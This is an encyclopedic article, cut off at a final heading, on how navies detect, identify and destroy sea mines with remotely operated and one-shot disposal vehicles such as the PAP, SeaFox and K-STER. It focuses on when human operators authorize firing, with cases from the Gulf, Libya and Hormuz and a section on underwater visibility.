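# Human authorization of sea-mine destruction by remotely operated and one-shot disposal vehicles

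## From a sonar contact to a disposal vehicle

A naval mine is an explosive weapon that lies or floats in the water until a ship touches it or comes close enough to set it off. In one method navies use to clear mines, a sonar operator finds an object that may be a mine, and a crew then sends a small uncrewed vehicle to look at it through a camera and, if necessary, blow it up. With most of these disposal vehicles, a person watches the picture, identifies the object and gives the order to fire. That order is the authorization. It covers one particular object and comes from someone with the authority to give it.

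Mines differ in their position in the water and in what sets them off. Bottom mines rest on the seabed and may sink partly or wholly into soft mud. Moored mines float at a set depth, held by a cable to an anchor. Drifting mines are unanchored and move with the wind and current. Disposal vehicles work mainly against bottom and moored mines, which tend to stay where the sonar found them. Contact mines go off when a hull strikes them, while influence mines have sensors that detect a ship's magnetic field, its noise, or the drop in water pressure under a moving hull.

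### Sweeping and hunting

Minesweepers tow gear through mined water. Mechanical gear cuts mooring cables so that the mines float to the surface, and influence gear produces a magnetic field and noise like a ship's so that mines explode at a safe distance. Both kinds act on every mine in their path, and the crew doesn't need to know where the mines are. Mine-hunting deals with one object at a time. *Mine Warfare* (1996), a U.S. Navy and U.S. Marine Corps manual for commanders and their staffs, describes it as "a one-on-one operation".

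Hunting is slower than sweeping but has several advantages. To sweep an influence mine, a crew has to trick its sensors, which is often difficult. A ship counter lets a set number of ships pass before the mine fires, so one sweep may achieve nothing. A delay device can keep a mine inert for as long as a year, and an inert mine does not respond to sweeping. In 1996 the US Navy had no sweep for pressure sensors. These features do not hinder a sonar operator, because a mine returns the same echo whatever its firing mechanism. Hunting is also safer for the ship, which can usually detect a mine before coming within range of its sensors, whereas a sweeper has to pass over or near the mine. *Mine Warfare* therefore gives hunting priority wherever the seabed allows it. *JP 3-15*, the US armed forces' joint doctrine of 2011, gives hunting a narrower role. Under it, crews hunt in a known minefield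 when sweeping is not feasible or desirable, or to check whether an area holds mines. It also describes hunting as less risky, more thorough and more likely to find the mines.

Minehunting requires a separate judgment about each object and a separate charge for each mine. The question of who may order an object's destruction therefore comes up with every contact. It hardly comes up during a sweep, because nobody judges individual objects.

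### From detection to neutralization

The sequence has four main stages: detection, classification, identification and neutralization. In detection, the operator examines sonar echoes from a stretch of seabed and water and marks any that stand out enough to need a closer look. Each marked echo is called a contact. The operator has not yet determined whether it resembles a mine.

To classify a contact, the operator examines it again, usually with a higher-resolution sonar, and the ship may move to view it from another side. The operator then calls it mine-like or not mine-like. Under U.S. Navy and U.S. Marine Corps rules, a contact that the operator cannot confidently rule out stays mine-like until identification proves otherwise. This is prudent because dismissing a mine may lead to the loss of a ship, whereas keeping a rock on the list wastes time. But it makes the label "mine-like" less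 informative, because it covers objects that nobody could make out as well as objects that look like mines.

The manual's next step is localization, in which the crew fixes the contact's position to a thousandth of a minute of latitude and longitude, or roughly two metres. This precision matters because a different crew may return to the object. A mine-hunting ship with its own vehicle or divers can finish with one contact before it looks for the next, a procedure that American crews call "blow as you go". The US Navy's mine-hunting helicopters of the 1990s could not destroy what they found, so their crews left the contacts for someone else, a procedure called "bumper pool". The second crew receives a position and a label, and has to find the object again and be sure that it is the right one.

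In identification, a diver or vehicle inspects the mine-like contact to determine whether it is a mine, perhaps of a known type, or a harmless object such as a boulder or lost anchor. The U.S. Navy and U.S. Marine Corps want identification to be optical, so that crews do not spend charges on harmless objects and commanders do not come to believe in a nonexistent minefield, which can close a sea lane as effectively as a real one. *How US used Navy divers, underwater drones to clear Strait of Hormuz* (Stephen, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* account of the clearance that followed the outbreak of the US-Israeli war with Iran. The International Maritime Organization had put the number of mines in the main shipping lanes at about 80. The only confirmed sighting the account cited came from a Pakistani survey vessel, and analysts found no clear satellite evidence for some of Iran's claims to have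 laid mines.

After an object is identified as a mine, someone still has to decide what to do about it. The commander may want a mine beside a pipeline moved before anyone sets off a charge, and intelligence staff may want a mine of an unfamiliar type kept intact.

Once the order is given, neutralization aims to destroy the mine or make it harmless. A charge that is large and close enough may set off the mine's own explosive, while a smaller one may wreck the mechanism or burst the case and flood it. The 1996 manual calls the first method countermining and only the second neutralization, but in ordinary use neutralization covers both. A neutralization charge gives no sure sign of success at the surface or on sonar, and a flooded mine case can still look like a mine. A diver or vehicle therefore has to go back and check, immediately if there is time and otherwise after the urgent work is done.

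### Why sonar seldom settles what an object is

An operator can use sonar echoes to judge an object's position, its approximate size and outline, and how strongly it reflects sound. Lettering, rust, and the fittings that distinguish a mine from a length of pipe show up poorly or not at all, and many harmless objects have the size and outline of a mine.

Minelayers can disguise a mine by coating its metal case to deaden the echo, using a non-metallic case, or choosing an irregular shape that operators do not associate with mines. These measures make operators more likely to miss a real mine. Minelayers can also lay dummies for operators to mistake for mines. *Oceanography and Mine Warfare* (2000), by the National Research Council, an American scientific advisory body, gives empty barrels as an example of what an enemy might lay among the mines to waste the hunters' time.

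The seabed often holds many harmless objects that resemble mines. American planners in 2000 sorted areas by the number of these objects per square nautical mile, from up to 14 in the least cluttered class to more than 40 in the most cluttered. The 1996 manual gives the example of a shipping channel half a nautical mile wide and ten long, an area of five square nautical miles. At 40 objects per square nautical mile, it would hold 200 harmless contacts. If an enemy had laid ten mines there and the sonar found everything, about one contact in 21 would be a mine. The same manual puts the average mission of a tethered disposal vehicle at 30 to 45 minutes per contact, so the harmless objects alone would take 100 to 150 hours. This estimate is rough because the average does not separate missions that end after inspection from those that end in an explosion, but it explains why the National Research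 Council thought that a few mines on a cluttered bottom could make a highly effective minefield.

A better sonar would shorten the list of contacts. The National Research Council's later study, *Naval Mine Warfare* (2001), pointed out that the amount of clutter depends on the sonar's resolution and how it processes the signal. Still, the US Navy planned to use an electro-optical sensor, which works with light, so that its helicopters could identify mines as well as detect and classify them. By 2011 *JP 3-15* listed laser identification of bottom mines among the helicopters' abilities. In the Strait of Hormuz in 2026, according to Stephen, uncrewed craft with high-resolution sonar searched for suspicious objects, and divers could then go down to a suspected mine. In these cases, sharper sonar has not replaced close inspection. They don't prove that sonar could never identify a mine, however,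 and they are all American, with clutter figures that are a quarter of a century old.

If a survey ship has charted the harmless objects along a route in peacetime, a mine-hunting crew can dismiss, without looking again, any contact that matches the chart in both position and appearance, and focus on the new ones. This works only where a survey has been done, and in 2001 the National Research Council expected the US Navy's database to remain sparse for a long time.

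### Divers, and the vehicles that took over from them

Identifying a sonar contact requires a close look, and neutralizing a mine requires carrying a charge to it and placing it correctly. Divers did both jobs before vehicles could do either. In the U.S. Navy and Marine Corps procedure, a team goes to the plotted position in an inflatable boat or other small craft. A diver searches by sight or with a hand-held sonar that sounds a tone in the earphones, then places the explosive after finding the mine. The same person therefore identifies the mine and places the charge in a single trip, within arm's reach of the mine.

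The manual limits divers to 200 feet (about 60 metres), or 300 feet with certain emergency breathing equipment, and they cannot dive that deep repeatedly because nitrogen builds up in the body. Divers can also set off some mines. Vernon Link, a British website, defines naval mines to include weapons triggered by a person as well as those that react to a vessel. A diver's equipment has a magnetic and acoustic signature, though it is faint compared with a ship's, and American disposal teams have trained with a device that measures how a mine's sensors would respond to it. Some mines also contain switches that detonate them if anyone lifts the case or tries to take it apart.

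Vehicles spared divers this danger but did not make them obsolete. According to Stephen, small teams in the Hormuz operation worked for four months, mostly at night, and divers attached charges by hand, although robotic craft could also destroy mines. At the end of November, Fletcher (2026), in *US blows up Iranian drone in struggle against magnetic mines*, described the clearance effort as still hotly contested.

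With a vehicle, the person who recognizes the mine is no longer beside it. A copper or fibre-optic cable, called a tether, carries the camera picture to the operator and the operator's commands back to the vehicle. How much the operator can see depends heavily on how clear the water is.

There are two kinds of disposal vehicle. A charge-laying vehicle leaves its explosive at the mine and withdraws, so the crew can recover and reuse the vehicle. A one-shot neutralizer has a built-in charge and is destroyed with the mine. In 2000, the National Research Council listed one such "expendable, torpedo-like device" among systems under development.

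### Identifying, deciding and firing

The four stages describe what happens to the object. The people involved do three things, which do not correspond exactly to the stages, as an invented case shows.

A mine-hunting ship is checking a ferry channel. The sonar operator marks a cylinder about a metre long, half sunk in sand, and cannot rule out a mine. The crew sends down a vehicle, and its pilot sees rolled hoops, a screw cap and heavy rust, and reports an oil drum. This step is identification, and it produces a report that is either true or false.

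The officer in charge must now decide what to do with the drum, since identifying it does not settle the question. The officer could leave it in place and note it on the chart so that the next survey crew can ignore it, have a team lift it out, or have it blown up so that it doesn't turn up as a contact on every future search. Two competent officers with the same accurate report might decide differently. If this officer leaves the drum alone, nobody takes the third step, firing, which means sending the command that sets off the charge.

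The identification, the decision and the firing can each change independently. In murky water the pilot might have seen only a dark shape, and the officer might have ordered the contact destroyed anyway, without an identification. Or the pilot might have mistaken the drum for a mine. After that false alarm, the order would have been reasonable and the charge would have fired correctly, but it would have been wasted. A machine can also take over one step without the others. Software that labels the drum in the camera picture does the identifying but leaves the decision to the officer. A vehicle that sets off its own charge once the officer has approved the target takes over only the firing.

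## How the two kinds of disposal vehicle work

The French PAP 104 is a charge-laying vehicle, and the German SeaFox is a one-shot neutralizer. Both work in much the same way until the operator recognizes a mine. The ship's sonar supplies a position, and the vehicle travels there attached to a cable while the operator watches a television picture. The two vehicles differ in what happens to the charge, which affects how late a person can still call off the explosion.

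### The PAP 104 from launch to explosion

Military Periscope's *PAP 104 Series ROV mine-neutralization vehicle* traces the PAP (*poisson auto-propulsé*, or self-propelled fish) to a requirement from GESMA, the French Navy's mine warfare centre. GESMA wanted a disposal device that could work up to 500 metres from its ship, at depths of 10 to 100 metres, for up to 20 minutes. It also had to be silent and almost entirely non-magnetic, presumably so that it would not set off the mine it was inspecting. Duranton and Vigne's *The PAP Mark 5 Optical Fibre Link* (1989) reports that navies had used the PAP since 1972 and that 11 navies then had more than 300 of the vehicles on 76 ships. Shephard Media's *ECA to supply consumables for PAP demining ROVs* dates the French Navy's deliveries to 1977 and expected the PAP to stay in French service until the mid-2020s.

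A French minehunter searches with a low-frequency sonar and classifies objects with a high-frequency one, partly from the acoustic shadow an object casts. Under the procedure in the French Ministry of Defence's *Guerre des mines*, crews must then identify by eye every echo classed as a possible mine, using the PAP's camera or divers. If the object is a mine on the seabed, the PAP places its charge against the mine and the crew recovers the vehicle. The ship moves off and drops a grenade in its wake, and the explosion triggers the charge. The sonar operator then checks the spot, where a successful shot leaves some debris around a crater several metres wide. The PAP can work down to 120 metres, about twice as deep as divers from the same ship.

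Later models had a longer reach. According to Army Recognition's *Navdex 2021 UK Navy displays Sandown-class minehunter HMS Penzance* (2021), the PAP 104 Mk 5 has a 2,000-metre fibre-optic cable, lights, a low-light black-and-white camera, a colour camera and its own high-resolution sonar, and its main load is a 100-kilogram charge. Army Recognition (2017) reported that the Mk 6 can carry a charge or a cable cutter and has some autopilot functions. A charge as heavy as the Mk 5's has to lie beside the mine, but the operator doesn't need to aim it precisely or work out where in the case the explosive sits.

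The Royal Navy bought the same vehicle and called it the Remote Control Mine Disposal System. Trinity Marine's *Royal Navy Remote Mine Disposal Submarine*, a surplus dealer's advertisement for retired ones, gives their weight as about 300 kilograms each without batteries. A sailor named Preston, who steered one from the minehunter HMS *Cattistock* in the Gulf in March 1991, described a run in *Minewarfare and Diving* (1991), a UK Ministry of Defence magazine for the navy's specialists.

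*Cattistock* located a moored mine one evening in 29 metres of water. The crew plotted it and went on hunting through the night. The next morning they fitted the vehicle with an explosive cutter, a small charge that severs a mooring wire, then relocated the mine and held the ship still. The vehicle entered the sonar beam and went down to the seabed, where Preston got a good television picture with the cutter's bar visible across it. Preston found the mine on the sonar screen, armed the charge on the mine warfare officer's order, and drove the vehicle at the mooring wire until the wire lay against the bar. Two red buttons on the motor controls closed the cutter around the wire and released it from the vehicle.

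The crew recovered the vehicle and backed the ship off more than 300 yards. After a 20-minute delay the cutter fired, the wire parted, and an Iraqi contact mine came to the surface. Divers packed it with explosive, lit a safety fuse and withdrew.

Preston mentions no further command after the two buttons. The delay gave the ship time to get clear, but nothing in the account suggests the crew could have used it to stop the cutter. In the French procedure, the charge lies on the seabed until someone drops a grenade, so the wait is also a chance to reconsider. The vehicle is the same in both cases, so this difference comes from the firing method.

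Before anyone put a camera near the object, *Cattistock*'s crew had also decided to dispose of it. They had planned since the evening to do so at daybreak, and they mounted the cutter on the basis of a sonar contact. Preston describes using the picture to line up a wire, not to identify the object floating above it. This was less risky than it sounds because the cutter brought the object to the surface, where the divers could see it before they blew it up.

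### Other vehicles that lay a charge

The US Navy began developing its own vehicle, now called the AN/SLQ-48, in San Diego in the mid-1970s and brought it into service in 1987, according to the Naval Undersea Museum's *Mine Neutralization Vehicles* (2016). It weighs 2,700 pounds, about 1.2 tonnes, and draws its power from the ship through a cable 1,067 metres long. Military Periscope's *AN/SLQ-48 Mine Neutralization System* reports that most such vehicles run on batteries instead, and that the navy is gradually retiring this one. When a vehicle runs on ship's power, the pilot can spend as long identifying an object as the ship can stay.

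The pilot sits in the ship's Combat Information Center and steers the vehicle first by the ship's sonar, then by the vehicle's own sonar, and near the target by a low-light television camera. *AN/SLQ-48*, a 1999 page by the Federation of American Scientists, describes the rest of the run. The pilot leaves a charge near a mine on the bottom, or fixes a cutter to the cable of a moored mine. A third kit, for destroying a moored mine where it floats, passed its operational evaluation in 1996. After the crew brings the vehicle back, the ship sends a coded sound signal through the water to set off the charge.

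Because the charge needs a signal, the crew can postpone or cancel the explosion. If they cancel it, a live charge remains on the seabed and somebody has to deal with it. FAS warned that even in ordinary use, the vehicle might leave behind an object that still looked like a mine on sonar, along with a charge that a later impact could detonate.

Italy's Pluto vehicles, built by Gaymarine, run on batteries. Pluto Plus can work for two to six hours, compared with the 20 minutes in the original French requirement for the PAP, so its pilot can study one doubtful object for a long time or go on to others in the same dive. It can also use a wireless link instead of the cable, which is better suited to counter-terrorism work. Saab's Double Eagle MuMNS carries up to three charges in a magazine and attaches them to mines with a manipulator arm, Janes reports, so an operator can place several before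 the vehicle has to return for more.

The Defender-Viper system fixes its charge to the mine with a nail. Defender is the vehicle, Viper is the charge with its nailing mechanism, and Tornado is the firing system. The Royal Navy put two of these systems aboard the support ship RFA *Lyme Bay* in 2026 for a mission to the Strait of Hormuz that would involve up to 15 countries, according to *Royal Navy Deploys New Mine-Hunting Drone as 15-Nation Hormuz Coalition Takes Shape* (Schuler, 2026).

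The operator works from a rugged laptop in a small boat, a shipping container or a ship's compartment. According to the Royal Navy, Defender can follow preset coordinates to the target or the operator can steer it by hand, and its software helps it hold its position while it sends back video and sonar images. The operator brings it up to the mine and fires the nail, which holds Viper to the case. Defender then backs away, unreeling a firing cable. Once it is at a safe distance, the operator calls out a warning and detonates Viper, and the crew hauls Defender in for its next run.

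The Royal Navy considers the system particularly good against buoyant mines just below the surface, because the nail holds the charge to the mine when there is nowhere to rest it alongside. The operator drives the nail into the object with great force before giving any command to detonate, so the identification ought to be finished before the nail goes in. If the officer in charge has second thoughts while Defender is backing off, the operator can withhold the command to detonate, but the charge is already nailed to the object. Other vehicles can also carry Viper. Janes reported that the Canadian company Deep Trekker carried it on a vehicle of its own, with remote detonation, at a NATO exercise in September 2025.

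### The Gulf in 1991

Iraq had defended the coast of occupied Kuwait with a belt of mines. O’Flaherty’s *The Gulf wars* gives a total of 1,270, of which 302 were bottom mines, 745 were moored, 141 were drifting and 82 were on beaches. European ships worked to clear them from March until 20 July 1991, and American and Japanese ships until 10 September. There seems to be no overall count of the mines destroyed by disposal vehicles rather than by divers or sweeps. Navy News (1991) reported that the British-led minehunting force had found 228 mines and destroyed 133 by April, but did not say how. According to the Naval Undersea Museum, the American minehunters USS *Avenger* and USS *Guardian* used the vehicle that became the AN/SLQ-48 in many operations, but the museum does not give the number of mines.

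HMS *Brocklesby*, a British minehunter that arrived after the ceasefire, did keep a tally of the 53 mines it destroyed, divided by method. The tally appears in a crew account in the UK Ministry of Defence magazine, written towards the end of four months of clearance. The ship also used the British version of the PAP.

| Type of mine | Destroyed by vehicle | Destroyed by divers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
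| LUGM 145 (moored) | 14 | 24 | 38 |
| UDM (bottom) | 7 | 4 | 11 |
| MYaM (moored) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Unidentified | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| All | 25 | 28 | 53 |

The crew made 133 vehicle runs, more than five for each mine the vehicle destroyed. On some runs the vehicle identified mines that divers then blew up. Others must have ended at the oil drums, ammunition boxes and fuel cans that were all the ship found in its first weeks off Kuwait. Guiver's account doesn't break the runs down, so the ratio can't be used as a false-alarm rate. The vehicle destroyed two objects that the crew counted as mines but couldn't identify by type.

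Divers ended up with the larger share because the equipment kept failing. Guiver lists misfiring charges and defective cable spools among the causes, and calls the proportion of misfires frustrating. The crew once found one of their own misfired charges near a mine, beside two more that another ship had laid earlier, so anyone returning to that mine also faced three unexploded charges.

On one run, *Brocklesby*'s vehicle identified a moored mine that was still joined to its anchor on the seabed, then released an armed charge too close to it. The mine exploded, "probably on impact" in Guiver's words, and destroyed the vehicle. O'Flaherty instead has the vehicle itself touching the mine, on the day after the ship had led a convoy into Kuwait's second reopened port. Guiver's version is probably the better one, since it appeared in the same year and reads as a crew member's account. In both versions,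 the mine exploded without a firing command, when the operator meant to place a charge or only to approach.

### SeaFox: finding the object again, looking and firing

SeaFox is 1.31 metres long and weighs 43 kilograms, according to Atlas Elektronik's *Mine Identification and Disposal System SeaFox*. It is light enough to operate from a rubber boat or a helicopter as well as from a minehunter. Naval Technology lists a maximum depth of 300 metres and an endurance of up to 100 minutes, depending on the task. The British Ministry of Defence ordered it in 2006 for the Hunt- and Sandown-class ships, which had carried the PAP.

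Before a run starts, another sonar has already fixed the object's position. The console can guide the vehicle there automatically, or the operator can steer it by hand. A fibre-optic cable carries the commands and pictures. SeaFox's own homing sonar finds the object again within minutes. The operator then looks at it through the camera and decides what it is. If it is a mine and the order stands, the operator moves the vehicle into position and fires the built-in charge. The explosion is supposed to set off the mine's explosive filling, and it destroys SeaFox as well.

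Atlas Elektronik calls this semi-autonomous disposal. The vehicle travels out and finds the mine again automatically, but its homing sonar may lead it to a nearby boulder instead, so the operator still has to tell the two apart.

Position matters more for SeaFox than for a PAP because SeaFox carries a shaped charge, which directs its blast in a narrow jet. A charge of about 1.4 kilograms can therefore do work for which a PAP Mk 5 carries 100 kilograms. The jet has to reach the mine's explosive, so the operator needs to see well enough to tell the parts of the object apart. Four reversible motors and a hover thruster help position the vehicle. Atlas Elektronik lists moored and floating mines among the vehicle's targets, along with "proud" ground mines, which stand clear of the seabed. A buried mine would be hard for the operator to see and aim at.

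SeaFox comes in several versions, and the differences affect when a crew has to decide whether to destroy a mine. SeaFox C, the combat version, carries the warhead. SeaFox I, the inspection version, is reusable, with rechargeable batteries and ballast in place of the warhead. SeaFox T is for training crews to operate the C. According to Naval Technology, all have nearly the same shape and size, so practice on one should carry over to the others.

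American crews have used the inspection and combat versions as a pair. MarineLink's *SeaFox Makes Minehunting a Breeze* (2013) describes a routine in which the inspection vehicle goes first and sends live sonar and camera data to the Combat Information Center. The crew compares this data with the ship's own sonar sweep to make sure both show the same object. If the object is a mine, they can prepare a combat vehicle. MarineLink says the inspection run takes 10 to 12 minutes, much less than divers or the older American vehicle would need. The 1996 manual gives 30 to 45 minutes for a tethered vehicle, but the two figures are not quite comparable, because a confirmed mine still needs a second SeaFox run. SeaFox does save time on boulders and oil drums, which need only the inspection run.

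The reusable version of SeaFox can also lay charges. It carries COBRA, a reloadable clip-on charge that crews used to dispose of several pieces of old ordnance during a 2011 exercise in the Baltic, according to Defaiya's *ATLAS ELEKTRONIK Enhances SeaFox Systems Capabilities* (2011). COBRA attaches to the target by nails, a harpoon or magnets, and a coded radio signal fires the military version from up to 22 kilometres away, Naval Technology reports. An operator can therefore place charges on several objects and fire them later. The term "one-shot" applies to SeaFox C, not to SeaFox as a whole.

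### Archerfish, K-STER and Minesniper

Three other neutralizers also relocate the target, inspect it and then fire. Archerfish, made by BAE Systems, finds its target with sonar and video and fires a shaped charge. The US Navy has it in service, and South Korea ordered it in 2023 for a new fleet of anti-mine helicopters. When the cable runs to a helicopter, the time an operator has to study an unclear image presumably depends on the helicopter's fuel as well as the vehicle's battery.

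K-STER is the PAP's descendant, developed in 2008 by the same French company, ECA Group, which is now part of Exail. Exail says operators can work from a ship or from land while an uncrewed boat launches the vehicle inside the minefield. According to Exail's *K-Ster C*, the warhead sits in a head that tilts from straight down to straight up. An operator can therefore point the charge at a mine on the seabed or one floating overhead without pitching the whole vehicle. Unmanned Systems Technology adds that K-STER hovers steadily in strong currents, which should make it easier to inspect the mine and aim the charge.

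Navies are still buying this kind of vehicle in large numbers. Army Recognition's *French Exail secures €40M deal for K-STER C mine neutralisation drones* (2026) reported an order worth about 40 million euros for several navies that Exail did not name. Janes describes an Exail contract for several hundred vehicles. It also describes a separate training version, the K-STER CT.

Minesniper, from Norway, gives its operator more help on the screen. The controls guide the operator through choosing a mission, checking the vehicle, preparing the weapon and launching. A main display then combines the camera, sonar and tactical pictures. Navigation is automatic. Kongsberg's *Minesniper Mk III* also lists "active target guidance" in the camera display, without explaining it. The term may mean that the software helps keep the vehicle on an object the operator has selected. If so, the software does part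 of the aiming but leaves identification to the operator.

The same system records the operator's screen and voice. This is one of the features in this group most relevant to authorization, because a reviewer could replay what the operator saw and hear what was said before the shot. As with SeaFox, the inspection and training version handles like the armed one.

### How late a crew can change its mind

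With a laid charge, the delay between the best view of the mine and the explosion is the time it takes to recover the vehicle and move the ship. Once the vehicle is safe and its battery no longer matters, the officer in charge has time to ask a superior or wait for a fishing boat to leave. But the view of the mine becomes outdated during the delay. A current might shift the charge, and nobody would see it with the camera back on deck. Defender-Viper shortens the delay and keeps the charge from moving, though the operator still fires from a distance.

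With a one-shot neutralizer, the operator can watch the mine up to the instant of firing and, as long as the cable holds, can steer away at any point before that. But an operator who has a last-minute doubt must resolve it while holding a small vehicle in the current on a battery that is running down, perhaps with an officer at the next console waiting for an answer. Steering away also leaves the crew with an armed vehicle to recover or abandon. Kongsberg lists a recovery basket among Minesniper's deck equipment, but the basket may be meant for the unarmed version.

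The American practice of sending an inspection vehicle first restores most of the opportunity to review the target that the one-shot design removes. Between the two runs, the crew can discuss a clear, recent picture for as long as it likes, and the combat vehicle's camera then provides a second look. The weak point is that the second vehicle has to find the same object, and an operator who expects to see a mine at that position might not look closely at what is there.

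A heavy charge can destroy a mine that nobody has properly seen. O'Flaherty recounts that British crews in Iraq in 2003 laid charges beside mine-like sonar contacts when mud had made their cameras useless. That would be hard to do with a shaped charge, which needs a visible target. The SeaFox design therefore makes it harder to skip identification, though I know of no evidence that its designers intended this.

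Operators can easily use a recoverable vehicle to inspect an object and then leave it alone. In the Red Sea in September 1984, the British minehunter HMS *Gavinton* found a clean object half-buried in mud in 42 metres of water. The pictures from its vehicle were inconclusive, according to Vernon Link, and the crew suspected a new type of mine. They sent a diver, who made the object safe on the seabed so that it could be raised whole, whereas blowing it up would have destroyed most of the evidence.

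### Off Libya in 2011

At the end of April 2011, during the Libyan civil war, NATO ships saw forces loyal to Muammar Gaddafi laying mines from inflatable boats off Misrata, a besieged port that depended on aid by sea. HMS *Brocklesby* used SeaFox to destroy one buoyant mine a mile from the harbour entrance. The mine held more than 100 kilograms of explosive, according to the British government's news story *Royal Navy clears Libyan harbour mine* (2011). The crew worked within range of artillery ashore, which is a reason to prefer a vehicle that makes a short run and does not have to be recovered.

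Accounts differ on how many mines there were at Misrata. World Navy (2011), reposting a navy report, counts three. Think Defence counts four, of which ships destroyed three and the fourth probably washed ashore, but it also quotes a Dutch ministry statement that two were gone and the search for a third was still on. The count of four may come from the number of boats that a French frigate saw laying mines. An allied ship disposed of at least one mine, but the British report does not give the method. The Dutch minehunter *Haarlem*, which joined the search later, carried the combat version of SeaFox. *Brocklesby*'s mine is the only one whose destruction these reports clearly attribute to SeaFox.

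HMS *Bangor* took over in June. Petty Officer Steve Moss, one of its two minehunting directors, operated SeaFox and also supervised the operations room, according to *HMS Bangor continues work off Libya* (2011). The person steering the vehicle could therefore be the same one who had overseen the sonar watch that found the contact.

In early October, off Tobruk, that watch found several objects about the size of a mine. Two were weapons. One was a corroded 2,000-pound mine 145 metres down, deeper than the French PAP can go, and the other was a torpedo. Both firing mechanisms had rusted away, so the weapons could have been left in place. The ship's captain, Neil Marriott, explained in *HMS Bangor destroys bombs off Libya* (2011) that he thought they might still go off by accident and that it was right to destroy them.

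SeaFox destroyed both, but it isn't clear which version was used. The October report describes the vehicle dropping demolition charges in place, which sounds like the reusable version with a COBRA charge, a product that had gone on show in London only weeks before. *HMS Bangor home from Libya mission* (2011), published that November, calls it a drone armed with explosive charges, which would fit the one-shot version just as well. The press officers may have worded the reports loosely. The two reports don't show whether *Bangor*'s operator watched the mine until the video cut out or fired after the vehicle had pulled back.

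## What the operator can tell from the camera

When an operator stops a vehicle beside an object, the camera picture is usually the main evidence for calling the object a mine. Australia's Huon-class minehunters use the Double Eagle, which, according to the Royal Australian Navy, has a searchlight, a low-light television camera and a short-range identification sonar. A fibre-optic link in its 1,000-metre tether carries the images to a console in the ship's operations room. The operator has to judge a three-dimensional object from a two-dimensional picture, often through murky water and while the current moves the vehicle.

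### What to look for

The outline is the easiest feature to see. Many bottom mines are cylinders, and others are truncated cones or have sloping sides. A moored mine is usually a rounded case floating underwater at the top of a cable. Few harmless objects look like that, although a lost buoy might.

An object's fittings are better evidence of what it is than its outline. A contact mine may have horns, the projecting switches that a hull strikes, and other mines have lifting lugs or covers over their sensors. Painted letters and numbers can reveal the type. These details often distinguish a mine from a drum of the same size, but they are small, so the operator loses sight of them first as the water gets murkier.

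An object's size is of limited help to the operator in identifying it. Nevis, Bryan and colleagues (2002), in *Object Detection Using a Background Anomaly Approach for Electro-Optic Identification Sensors*, call human operators unparalleled at recognizing objects but doubt that they can tell a 68-inch object from a 72-inch one on a screen. That difference, about 10 centimetres in 1.8 metres, may be all that separates two types of mine.

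A camera can show fine detail under good conditions. Gilson (2020), in *Remote Mine Identification from Man-Portable UUVs*, describes a trial in Jervis Bay, Australia, where an uncrewed vehicle passed 5 metres above an object left over from an earlier exercise. The water was about 20 metres deep and moderately cloudy. The still picture showed a cylindrical ground mine and the rope and carabiner used to lower it. Gilson works for the company that made the camera and presumably chose a good picture, so the trial shows what is possible rather than what operators usually see.

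Burial hides part of a mine's outline. A cylinder half sunk in mud can look like a pipe or a log, and its fittings may be on the buried side. HMS *Gavinton*'s crew had this problem in the Red Sea. Marine growth covers lettering and rounds off edges until a mine looks like a rock. Growth can also be a clue, since an object without any probably hasn't been in the water long.

Colour is unreliable because water absorbs red and yellow light close to the surface. In *Human Factors Issues When Operating Unmanned Underwater Vehicles*, a review for the Canadian defence research agency, Ho, Pavlovic and colleagues (2011) note that a blue object may look green. They also write that divers who can't see sometimes feel the object and estimate its size in arm's lengths, but an operator on the ship has no equivalent of touch.

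### How far away a dark object disappears

Water weakens a beam of light by absorbing and scattering it. The IOCCG (2019), an international ocean-colour group, describes this loss as exponential, meaning that each metre removes the same fraction of the remaining light. The beam attenuation coefficient, c, is the rate of loss per metre. Its inverse, 1/c, is the attenuation length, which Voss (1992) recommends as a natural scale for underwater imaging. In water with c = 1 per metre, about 37% of the light in a beam remains after one metre.

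This loss also governs contrast, for a reason that Zaneveld and Pegau (2003), in *Robust underwater visibility parameter*, set out. A camera pointed at an object receives light from the object itself, plus daylight that the water scatters into the line of sight along the way. A camera pointed just beside the object receives light from the background, plus the same scattered daylight. Subtracting one from the other cancels the scattered part, and the difference that remains shrinks as exp(−cr), where r is the distance. For a camera looking horizontally, the background is equally bright at every distance, so contrast, which is the difference divided by the background, shrinks at the same rate:

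C(r) = C₀ exp(−cr)

Here C₀ is the contrast close up. Its magnitude is 1 for a black object, the largest value a dark object can have. An object disappears when the magnitude of C(r) falls to T, the smallest contrast an observer can detect, so a black object is visible out to a distance of ln(1/T)/c.

The threshold has to come from experiment. R. J. Davies-Colley found that people lost sight of a black disk 200 millimetres across at a distance of about 4.8/c, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.8%. Zaneveld and Pegau repeated the test with the same kind of disk in coastal water, estuaries, rivers and lakes, under clear and overcast skies. The observer looked through an inverted periscope and moved away until the disk's edge vanished. Their result was 4.55/c, about 5% less, and they considered the difference well within experimental error.

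| c (per metre) | Contrast left at 1 metre | Disappears at 4.8/c | Disappears at 4.55/c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 82% | 24 m | 22.8 m |
| 1 | 37% | 4.8 m | 4.6 m |
| 3 | 5% | 1.6 m | 1.5 m |

In the murkiest of these cases the object vanishes at little more than the length of a SeaFox.

These distances are limits for noticing a dark shape. Zaneveld and Pegau, who had mine warfare in mind, warn that their method can't predict whether anyone will see letters, numbers or other small details. An operator therefore has to bring the vehicle closer to identify the object, and contrast improves quickly as the vehicle approaches. At half the limiting distance, contrast is about 9%, eleven times the contrast at the limit.

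The formula also assumes daylight, a nearly black object, a horizontal view and a human eye. A pale object needs a longer calculation. An operator looking straight down can't see as far, because the background light also changes with depth. The formula then uses c + K instead of c, where K is the rate at which daylight fades with depth. With c = 1 and K = 0.2, the limit drops from 4.8 to 4 metres. A camera and monitor may also need more contrast than the eye. If the operator could not see anything below 5% contrast on the screen, the three distances in the table would be 15, 3 and 1 metres.

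A crew can measure c before launch with an instrument that shines a beam through a short path of water. Zaneveld and Pegau found that a reading in green light, with a small correction, predicts the visible distance to within about 10%. But the reading applies only to the water where the crew took it. Osofsky and Stefanick, in *EOID Model Validation and Performance Prediction*, had to model optical properties that varied with depth, and a forecast made from clear water near the surface would be wrong if there were a cloudy layer over the seabed.

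### Why a lamp helps less than expected

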